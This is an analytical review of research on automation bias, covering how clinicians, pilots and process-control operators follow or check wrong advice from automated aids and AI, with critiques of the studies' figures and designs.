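Designers often make an aid more sensitive so that it catches more targets, but this usually produces more false prompts too. Radiologists want to work out why each mark is there, and pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from their collision-avoidance system as genuine. Responding to false prompts leaves less time for the search, so people may do worse even on cases where the aid's advice is correct. An interaction error can occur in this way even though the person is not following the advice.

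Alberdi and colleagues call the last two routes in the table "normative reliance", because a rational decision-maker would do the same. They reserve "trust" for a feeling that may be much stronger or weaker than experience with the aid justifies. The distinction helps explain their mammography results, in which readers made more errors with the software in some cases even though they could report mistrusting it. Alberdi and colleagues also found signs that readers relied on the software most when a cancer was hard to detect and they had little other evidence to use.

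The graph is a set of hypotheses about which causes may contribute. It does not show how strong each cause is, and Alberdi and colleagues expect the strengths to differ between systems, users and cases. It is still useful for anticipating how a remedy could fail. For example, a clinic might make readers record a provisional decision before they see the prompts. This may restore a full search, but the extra step adds to time pressure, which can shorten the search again. It also does not help a reader whose provisional decision is already stricter because she knows the prompts are coming.

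### What people report and what they accept

If trust affects how much people check automated advice, a questionnaire about trust should identify those at risk of not checking. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) developed a scale for a person's tendency to be complacent across many situations, which they treat as similar to trust but distinct from it. Other questionnaires measure how much someone trusts a particular tool. Alberdi and colleagues cite studies in which such ratings strongly predicted how often people used a tool, but a person can use a tool often and still reject its mistakes.

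*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust and acceptance separately. In this online pilot study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, its transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was correct and won or lost points accordingly.

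Participants accepted half of the 748 wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. These figures count 50 cases with no recorded decision as rejections. Without those cases, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones. Yet they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on the seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors.

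Feedback did not noticeably reduce participants' acceptance of wrong recommendations. The first wrong recommendation came after four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Acceptance of the ten later wrong recommendations averaged 51%, but the cases differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The study suggests that a hospital can't infer from low average trust in bad advice that its staff will reject it. The averages do not establish that participants distrusted the advice and took it anyway, as some participants in flight simulations seem to have done. Wrong recommendations would still have a lower average trust rating if every participant trusted the wrong recommendations she accepted and distrusted the ones she rejected. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may not have recognised an error before accepting it, and they did not test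 how each person's trust related to her own decisions.

The study also cannot show how much of the acceptance was automation bias. Nobody judged the cases without advice, so some participants may have accepted a wrong diagnosis because they did not know the right one. Most were nurses, and the task was not meant to test whether they could diagnose on their own. The aid was right only 47.6% of the time, which is far too low for clinical use. Participants still made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with the 52% they would have got right by rejecting every diagnosis the aid suggested.

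Two other results provide weak evidence about the rival explanations. Self-confidence had no clear association with trust in the recommendations, but the questions were about life in general, such as whether hard work solves problems, whereas Lee and Moray's account concerns confidence in the task at hand. Participants also trusted the advice less on cases they considered hard to diagnose. They may have rejected more of it, or relied on it anyway because they had nothing better.

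### Whether it is a bias at all

Moray's objection to the word "complacency" rests on an argument about sampling. Someone with several displays to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so the best plan is to look at each one as often as its behaviour warrants, which is seldom for a very reliable system. Even someone who follows this plan perfectly will therefore miss some failures. Moray calls an operator complacent only if she looks less often than the best plan requires, and sceptical if she looks more often.

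Wickens and Dixon argue that operators with a heavy workload may depend on an aid they know is unreliable because they need their attention for other tasks. If so, they are accepting errors on the aided task to do better on the others, and an experimenter who scores only the aided task will mistake a sensible choice for a lapse.

The argument implies a rule for a single output. A person should check it when

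*p × q × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *q* is the chance that checking would catch the error, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose an uncaught error takes *L* = 300 minutes to fix, while a check takes *c* = 2 minutes and catches a fraction *q* = 0.8 of errors. If the aid is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worth making. If the aid is wrong 0.5% of the time, a check saves only 1.2 minutes, which is less time than it takes. The break-even error rate is *c/(qL)*, or about 0.8% in this example, and it varies widely with the circumstances.

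| Circumstances | Checking pays if the aid is wrong more often than |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 time in 120 |
| Other work is urgent, so 2 minutes of checking costs as much as 6 | 1 time in 40 |
| Errors are hard to see, so a check catches only 25% | 1 time in 38 |
| A colleague also checks and independently catches 80% of errors | 1 time in 24 |
| An uncaught error costs ten times as much | 1 time in 1,200 |

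A heavy workload therefore reduces checking under this account, as it does in the attention model, so observing that drop is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The row that includes a colleague also gives a rational version of social loafing, since each person's check is worth less if the other will catch most errors anyway. But if both reason this way and neither checks, every error gets through.

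Checking can also do harm if it leads someone to reject correct advice. Suppose the aid is wrong 2% of the time and checking leads the user to overrule 1% of its correct outputs, with the same loss of 300 minutes each time. These mistakes lose an average of 0.98 × 0.01 × 300 = 2.9 minutes per check. The benefit of checking falls from 4.8 minutes to 1.9, slightly less than the 2 minutes the check takes.

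The result of the rule depends on whose time and losses it includes. A nurse spends her own time on a check, but the patient suffers most of the harm if she skips it and the advice is wrong. Skipping the check may be rational given the pressures on her and still be wrong for the patient. That is a good reason not to blame her, but it doesn't make the arrangement safe.

To show that people check too little, an experimenter needs to record how often they check as well as how many errors they miss. She also needs to know the aid's error rate, how often a check would succeed, and what participants stand to gain or lose across all their tasks. The results are evidence of a bias if participants would have done better overall by checking more, or if they don't check more when the stakes or the aid's error rate go up. The clearest case is one in which checking takes almost no effort. In laboratory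 tasks that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick modelled on flight monitoring, participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were completely reliable, yet many still followed the aid when those instruments contradicted it. To defend this as rational monitoring, one would have to assume that glancing at the instruments took considerable effort.

Other results suggest that people do adjust. When Wickens and colleagues gave student drone pilots an alarm that tended to miss faults, the pilots looked less at the ground search, presumably to watch the gauges themselves. This shift follows the rule, though it doesn't establish that they watched the gauges enough.

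The objection is weaker against people who look without taking in what they see, since they have already spent much of the time and effort that checking takes. It also assumes that people know roughly how often the aid fails. An aid that is wrong 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting 100 outputs in a row right, and in the first example above, anyone using it should check every output. An operator who stops checking after such a run won't learn that she has underestimated the error rate unless the errors she accepts have consequences she can see.

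### Agreement that counts twice

People may also underestimate the chance of an error because the aid agrees with them. Suppose two diagnoses start out equally likely, and a doctor's own evidence makes one of them 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. The aid uses the same evidence and produces the same odds. If she treats its answer as independent, she multiplies the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But the aid's answer adds no new information, so the right figure is still 80%. She now believes that the chance of being wrong is 6% instead of 20%, and a further test that was worth doing may no longer seem worthwhile.

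Correlation neglect is economists' term for treating overlapping evidence as independent. An MIT news article, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), gives the example of a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as verification of a wrong diagnosis. The article reports on *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which models a person and an AI that each hold a set of cues. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person combines the two sets according to how far she recognises the overlap and how much weight she gives the AI. Treating the sets as independent does no harm when there is no overlap, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also shows in a related model.

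When an AI has exactly the same evidence as a person, counting it twice makes her overconfident but does not change her yes-or-no answer. Her answer can change when the AI has only some of her cues, because she then gives those too much weight. Suppose she has 20 equally informative cues and would be right 84.1% of the time alone. The AI has 10 cues, 9 of which she also has, and would be right 76.0% of the time alone. By Kong and colleagues' formula, if she gives the AI's evidence full weight and ignores the overlap, her accuracy falls to 83.4%. When more than half of the AI's cues duplicate hers, making it more capable can reduce her accuracy further. The loss in this example is small, so false confidence may be the more serious effect when a person can still look further.

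There is little evidence yet that people using AI make this mistake. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The overlap in these data was too low to estimate firmly how well people allowed for it. The data showed much more clearly that people relied too little on the AI in this task, giving it about 28% of the weight that a fully rational person would have. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone would still have done better than people working with it.

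## Experiments with pilots and flight simulations

In a flight simulator, experimenters can show people wrong automated advice beside a correct gauge and count how many follow each, which they cannot do with a mammogram. They can also present the same events to people with and without an aid, to test whether wrong advice is worse than no advice.

### The same hundred events with and without an aid

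In *Automation*, the final report of a project for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that she, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short trials on a desktop computer, which took a little over an hour in all. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into the red. There were 100 such events. A gauge in the red went back to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who wasn't watching missed it.

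Half the participants had an aid, a message panel that displayed events and which button to press. It gave no message for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, while those without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Nearly all of the aided group's misses were therefore errors inherited from the aid. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nine of 39 followed all six, and only one followed none. Some pressed the wrong button on the aid's instruction after responding correctly to the same kind of event many times, so these errors did not come from a lack of knowledge.

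The report's discussion section contains an error that could mislead anyone who quotes it. It puts accuracy on the six unannounced events at 97% without the aid and 65% with it. The 97% fits the average of 0.18 misses, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six gives 59%. The 65% may have come from the other kind of error, since 3.92 is 65% of six. The statistical test for missed events also seems to cover only 64 people, but the aided group's averages add up exactly to its overall score. This suggests that the averages describe the whole group and that the 64 is a misprint.

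Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. Yet the group with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68 for the other group.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
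| Silence | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

Skitka does not report the unaided group's score of 6.0 on those events, which is calculated from the group's total. The aid led to about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If people kept behaving in the same way and the two kinds of failure stayed equally common, the benefit would disappear once the aid failed on about a fifth of events, compared with 12% in this experiment.

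The unaided group's 97% on the six events looks too high, because the same people responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. They received no messages, so the six events should have been no easier for them than the rest. The scoring probably explains the difference. Pressing any button counted as noticing one of the six events, but the other events required the right button. The same lenient rule applied to both groups, so it can't explain the gap between them, but it does mean that 3% isn't the rate at which unaided people responded incorrectly.

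The aided group did not do significantly better at the joystick tracking task than the unaided group, and its members rated the work as just as difficult and said they tried just as hard. These results give little support to the idea that they neglected the gauges in order to do better at something else.

The participants underestimated the aid's reliability. At the end they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when both true figures were about 94%. They believed that it failed about three times as often as it did, yet they had followed most of its wrong instructions. They made these estimates after some failures, however, so they may have rated the aid more highly during the trials.

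Participants who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This fits the idea that people treat an aid as a teammate, but someone who had just relied on an aid for an hour might describe it that way whatever their reason for relying on it. The evidence on perceived reliability is harder to use because the report contradicts itself. According to its text, people who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in its table are in the opposite direction.

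### Ignoring the gauge or never looking at it

A participant who followed a wrong instruction may have read the gauge and discounted it, or may never have read it. Skitka tried to distinguish between these explanations with written scenarios in which participants did not have to look for information.

In one of them, 70 students imagined flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Mosier and others had staged a similar event in a full flight simulation in 1992. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The choices differed in the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, each 90%, 80% or 50%, and in how far away the nearest airport was. (Another passage of the report gives the top figure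 as 99%.)

People might make commission errors because they trust a computer more than a gauge, or because they don't check the gauge. If they trust the computer more, they should still favor it when told what both show. Students given both readings showed almost no preference on average, scoring 0.01 on a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer. They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. The averages were also close to zero in scenarios about an overheating car (−0.01, with 69 students) and a nuclear reactor (0.04, with 61). Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors fail to seek out other evidence but do not discount evidence they have.

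An average of zero could hide two opposite biases, and in the airliner scenario individual scores did cluster around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this to mean that some people favour computers and others favour gauges. But the clusters may only reflect how people broke ties. A careful person who always chose the more reliable source, and broke ties the same way each time, would get exactly these scores. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. The computer was more reliable in another six and the gauges in the remaining six, so those 12 cancel out. Siding with the computer on every tie would therefore give a score of 6/18, or 0.33, and siding with the gauges would give −0.33.

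The scenarios are good evidence against a general preference for machines, but weaker evidence about what happened in the monitoring task. A student who reads that one source is right 80% of the time and another 50%, and must pick one, has little to do except compare the numbers. She has no joystick to hold and no ten-second limit. The scenarios also describe the gauge's reading in writing, which makes it very unlikely that she will look at the information without taking it in, a central case in Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model.

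The car and reactor scenarios suggested that some participants in the monitoring task may have followed wrong instructions because they preferred acting to waiting. The aid's messages always called for action, while the gauges usually called for none or for a different action. Skitka tested this explanation by changing which source called for action. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it called for a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when they did (−0.38). A preference for action could therefore explain part of the 3.92 wrong instructions that people followed, independently of automation.

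Skitka calls this preference a bias, but it could be sensible. Suppose a source that is right 80% of the time indicates that the reactor is overheating, and one that is right 90% of the time indicates that it isn't. If the sources err independently and the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with, the chance of overheating is still about 31%. Few supervisors would keep a reactor running with that risk, even though the more reliable source indicates that it isn't overheating. The students were more willing to shut down when a mistake could release radiation. In the car scenario, they leaned towards stopping when the neighbourhood was safe but showed no such preference when it was dangerous. We would expect both patterns from people who consider how harmful each mistake would be.

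### Professional pilots and the cues they remember

Students with a few minutes of practice may not behave like airline crews. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Mark Burdick observed professional pilots in simulated flight. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The scenarios gave them chances to make both omission and commission errors.

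The experimenters also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. This made no significant difference, although under the effort-saving explanation more accountable pilots should check more. Pilots may already feel so responsible because of their work that an experimenter can add little. However, pilots who said they felt personally accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only when they looked through the results afterwards. A sense of accountability may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may describe themselves as accountable.

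When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely reports that an instrument confirmed the aid's message may never have looked at the instrument, or may have looked and seen what he expected. His report is therefore weak evidence that he checked the aid.

### Advice on ice and storms

In the student experiment, participants could have chosen the correct buttons without the message panel's instructions. Other researchers have studied aids for harder problems, where an expert may benefit from advice.

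Ice on an aircraft's wing or tail can make it stall, meaning the airflow over that surface breaks down and it no longer produces the force the aircraft needs. The right response depends on where the ice is, and the pilot often can't see it. In a survey of regional airline pilots, 93% of the 386 who replied said they detect ice mainly by eye, though the tail isn't visible from the cockpit.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two kinds of display for in-flight icing. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what action to take. The information was right 70% of the time.

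With both displays, pilots did worse with wrong information than with none. The project's summary, *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), reports stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Bragg and colleagues do not say whether the last two figures combine the displays. If they do, and if the aid was right on 70% of all approaches, then pilots with an aid stalled on about 39% of approaches, compared with 30% for pilots without one. On these figures, an aid would have to be right more than 83% of the time to reduce stalls.

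The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. With a status display, the pilot has to work out a response, and in doing so she may notice that the stated location of the ice does not fit how the aircraft is handling. A command display lets her skip that step. The effect of unfamiliar conditions fits the suggestion by Alberdi's group that people rely on an aid when they have little else to go on. Unfamiliarity also makes these errors harder to classify. The shaking gave pilots some evidence against the wrong advice, but a pilot who had never encountered that kind of ice may not have known how to interpret it, so her mistake may reflect ordinary uncertainty rather than a failure to use what she knew.

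The researchers drew slightly different lessons in their two accounts. Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In their summary, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, are more open to commands when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even if this sometimes risks a wrong action.

An aid can also mislead people who do look at the evidence. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to choose new routes around bad weather. Ten sketched routes on a map while the computer worked out fuel, arrival times and the best altitudes. Ten could also ask the computer to suggest a route. For the remaining ten, the computer suggested a route automatically at the start of each case.

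One of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was set up so that the computer would give bad advice. It treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route that passed between two severe thunderstorms. One of the ten pilots who only sketched routes chose that one, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. This is weaker evidence of harm than the icing results, because with groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as one against four about 30% of the time. The pilots who only sketched still had a good deal of help from the computer, so the experiment tests the effect of its suggestions but not the effect of having a computer aid at all.

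The pilots who received the suggestion automatically almost certainly looked at alternatives. Nine of the ten worked out at least one quite different route in detail, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. Several drew a better route to the west, rejected it because it ran into moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route. They did not examine that route in the same way or consider that the storms beside it might grow. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

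Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this and attribute the problem to what each design led pilots to look at. In an earlier case, pilots who sketched their own routes had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where the route passed closest to a storm. There they began to wonder whether the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten kept further away. Nearly all the pilots with access to suggestions looked at the computer's finished route on the national map, thought it looked fine and accepted it. Both routes were safe in that case, and the habit caused problems only later, when the computer suggested a poor route.

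The pilots used the other evidence to judge their own alternative and kept the computer's suggestion as the default. This doesn't fit either of the explanations that the scenario studies tried to separate, because the pilots neither skipped the evidence nor treated it as worthless. Simply making people look at more information might not help if they use it to examine every option except the computer's suggestion.

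The suggestions also prevented errors. In another case, four of the ten pilots who only sketched went south around a storm into a headwind, so they used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of them had never opened the wind map. All ten pilots who were automatically given the computer's suggestion went north. In the Cheyenne case, one pilot who worked without suggestions went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the better route required.

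### Aids that fail too often

The aid in the student experiment failed 12 times in 67 minutes, the icing aid was wrong 30% of the time, and the flight-planning computer gave dangerous advice in one case out of four. No airline would keep equipment that failed this often. Experimenters use such high failure rates because they need enough failures to count, but these rates distort their results in two opposite ways.

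Frequent failures of the aid in experiments make automation bias look more common than it is. The students with the aid missed 2.44 of every 100 events because it had been silent, or 244 in 10,000. If a real aid were silent on one event in 10,000, its users would make only one such error in 10,000 events, even if they missed every event it failed to report. Rarer failures would also change the balance between benefit and harm. An icing aid that was wrong 1% of the time would reduce stalls from 30% to about 19%, if pilots responded to it as they did in the experiment.

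But they probably would not respond in the same way, because frequent failures also keep people on their guard. The students came to believe that their aid failed on nearly a fifth of events. A pilot whose aid has been right for years has no such warning and will probably monitor it less, whether out of learned carelessness or, as Moray would argue, because the aid's record warrants it. Researchers who disagree about whether people are biased should therefore agree that a simulator understates the chance of missing any one failure. A 41% miss rate may be closer to the lower end of what to expect in service.

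Running an experiment at a realistic failure rate would take too long. If the aid failed on one event in 10,000, each student would need to work for about 111 hours to encounter one failure. A shorter design gives each participant one failure after a long run of correct advice. This is closer to real flying, where the first failure may be the only one a pilot sees, but it produces only one observation per person. With 40 participants, a miss rate of 41% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. An average over six failures, such as the one Skitka reports, is more precise, but it combines the first failure with later ones, when some participants had learned to watch more closely.

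Even with this design, being in an experiment would affect how participants behave. They know they are being tested, and the experimenters had told the students that the aid would sometimes be wrong. Missing a gauge endangers no one, which could make participants careless, but expecting something to go wrong could make them more alert than on a routine flight. Which effect is stronger may differ between students and pilots.

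The student experiment also gave participants gauges that were always right, which made errors easy to define, since anyone who followed the aid against a gauge was wrong. Real gauges can fail, so a pilot whose engine gauge conflicts with a warning has to decide which is wrong. If the warning system has been more reliable, following it is more likely to be correct. She will sometimes shut down a healthy engine as a result, and an investigator who knows how the flight ended may find it hard to tell her decision from automation bias.

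## Experiments in simulated process control

The flight experiments showed that people follow wrong advice even when a correct gauge is available, but they rarely showed how much people had checked first. Skitka's written scenarios could not show this either, because they gave participants every reading. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology instead made participants click to see each reading from a simulated plant, and logged every click.

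### A plant that logs its operator's checks

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. Its five subsystems control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and run automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve, a valve stuck open or a failed sensor. A red alarm then lights up, and the operator has to find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which she controls the affected subsystem by hand. If she chose the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and she continues by hand until she has completed the right one. Meanwhile, she must record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

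An aid can diagnose the fault for the operator. She can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, each of which then stays visible for ten seconds. The researchers know which readings are needed to check each diagnosis. An easy fault takes two readings and a medium one takes three or four. The hardest faults take two readings and two control actions, because two possible causes look alike until the operator intervenes. The researchers can therefore use the log to calculate the share of necessary checks she completed before ordering the repair.

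This measure shows when people accept a correct diagnosis without checking it, which a count of errors would miss. But the standard is strict, since confirming every diagnosis beyond doubt may not be worth the time if the aid is nearly always right. Clicking to display a reading also doesn't prove that the person paid attention to it.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced the measure in 2008. Only some of their participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis. Those who followed it had generally not opened all the readings they needed, and few people who had opened them all made the mistake. Participants who had never seen the aid fail did less checking than those who had.

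*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a companion experiment that trained 24 participants on the same kind of task. Some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others were only told that it might fail. Experiencing missed alarms made participants watch the alarm function more closely and reduced their omission errors, but it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more or reduce their commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 75% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants seem to have learned that the alarm could fail without concluding that the diagnosis could fail too.

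### The same faults with more or less help

Manzey and colleagues then asked whether people check less when an aid does more of the work. They trained 56 engineering students for about four and a half hours, tested their knowledge of the faults, and divided them into four groups of 14. The first group had no aid. The second had an aid that named the fault, the third had one that also listed the actions to take, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told the students with an aid that it was highly reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

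The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, the aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults and then misdiagnosed a nineteenth.

| What the aid did | Time to identify a fault | Time with oxygen out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
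| Also listed the actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

Of the 14 students without an aid, 1 (7%) misdiagnosed the nineteenth fault, compared with 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%). Errors inherited from the aid therefore account for at least 36 of the 43 percentage points. These are commission errors in the strict sense, because the readings unambiguously contradicted the aid and the students knew how to interpret them.

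The aids still prevented more misdiagnoses than they caused. Students without an aid diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly in the middle blocks, while students with one were right almost every time the aid was. Over 18 faults, that difference amounts to about 1.6 fewer misdiagnoses per student, compared with the 0.36 added by the aid's wrong diagnosis of the nineteenth. If students always responded to wrong diagnoses as they did to this one, the benefit would disappear once the aid was wrong on about 21% of faults.

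The most automated aid did not produce more commission errors, though with 14 students in each group the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. It did change how students checked the diagnosis. Those who used it ordered repairs sooner, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis. On the hardest faults, they tended to open the necessary readings but skip the control actions that would have confirmed or ruled out the diagnosis. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others on a version of the same task, people who used the most automated aid spent more time checking. That aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. Manzey and colleagues point out that the veto period had a fixed length, so operators could not save time by agreeing quickly.

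The results only weakly supported Bainbridge's concern about fading skill. In the last block, the students who had used any of the three aids were no worse at diagnosing faults by hand than at the start. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen steady, while the other two aided groups had improved with practice. Skills had only a few hours to fade, so the effect could be much larger after years with an automated system.

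### Checking everything and seeing nothing

On average, the students completed 93.5% of the necessary checks while the aid was right, and this share did not fall over the three blocks. The readings they gave up were useful but not essential, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than like carelessness.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. These 11 kept to their usual pace, while the students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit.

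The other seven students had skipped part of the check, which could have been sensible if only time mattered. Suppose a full check takes 15 seconds and always works, and a wrong repair adds two minutes. Checking then saves time only if the aid is wrong more than one time in eight, and it was wrong one time in 19. Saving time doesn't justify what the other 11 students did, because they had already spent the time on a full check.

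A follow-up experiment tested whether the earlier participants had really failed to take in the readings. Another 88 engineering students used the aid that carried out the repairs. It gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. As soon as each student had accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown.

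| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not completed the check. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as they would have seen if the aid had been right, but the meter had shown a much lower one. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't explain why. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar trouble remembering.

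Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to notice it. Another possible explanation is faulty memory. The professional pilots in Mosier's study remembered cues that had never appeared, and a student who had just accepted a diagnosis might likewise remember a reading that matched it. But the first experiment supports the attention account, since students who noticed a contradiction and then forgot it should have slowed down when they saw it. Under either explanation, very few students seem to have weighed the evidence and decided to trust the machine over it.

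The follow-up also gives the best evidence in this series that seeing an aid fail makes people more careful. Of the students who had seen it fail, 5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of those who had not. The students who had seen a failure also completed more of the necessary checks, 97% against 92%, without taking significantly longer. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking, so trust ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that they were becoming less careful.

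These results are hard to reconcile with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Instructions do seem to have had little effect, since the researchers had warned every student to check. Direct experience of a wrong diagnosis reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. However, the comparison is based on only 11 errors, and the students had seen the first failure no more than about two hours earlier. The experiment does not show whether a single failure would keep an operator careful for a year.

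A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors, although learned carelessness predicts that it should. Twenty correct diagnoses in an afternoon may be too few to test that idea. The proportion of people who follow a first wrong diagnosis ranges from about 20% to 75% across experiments on this simulator, so none of these figures can be treated as a general rate for process control.

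### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at any stage or took over a later stage. Within each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

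| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

They called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The ranking method ignores the size of a difference and treats any difference that a small experiment failed to establish as no difference. The average correlations for workload and awareness are barely distinguishable from zero.

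The effect seemed strongest where automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Stopping automation before this step has become a popular design rule, but the −0.90 figure rests on only two experiments, both from Manzey's group. In one of them, the AutoCAMS experiment with four groups, students who received recommended actions returned to manual work as well as those who received only a diagnosis. The decline appeared when the aid also carried out the actions, one stage later than the rule implies.

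Performance after a breakdown, when the aid has stopped helping, also doesn't measure automation bias, which concerns what people do when the aid gives wrong advice. The meta-analysis counted commission errors as a measure of situation awareness, along with questionnaires and measures of how much people looked at, so its correlation of −0.29 can't show whether more automation leads people to follow more wrong advice.

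Results on that question differ between experiments. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong commands did more harm than wrong information about where the ice was. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from a military command task but found no such difference themselves. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. In AutoCAMS, a student who accepts a diagnosis has nearly settled which repair to order, so a list of actions adds little, whereas a pilot who learns where the ice is still has to work out a response.

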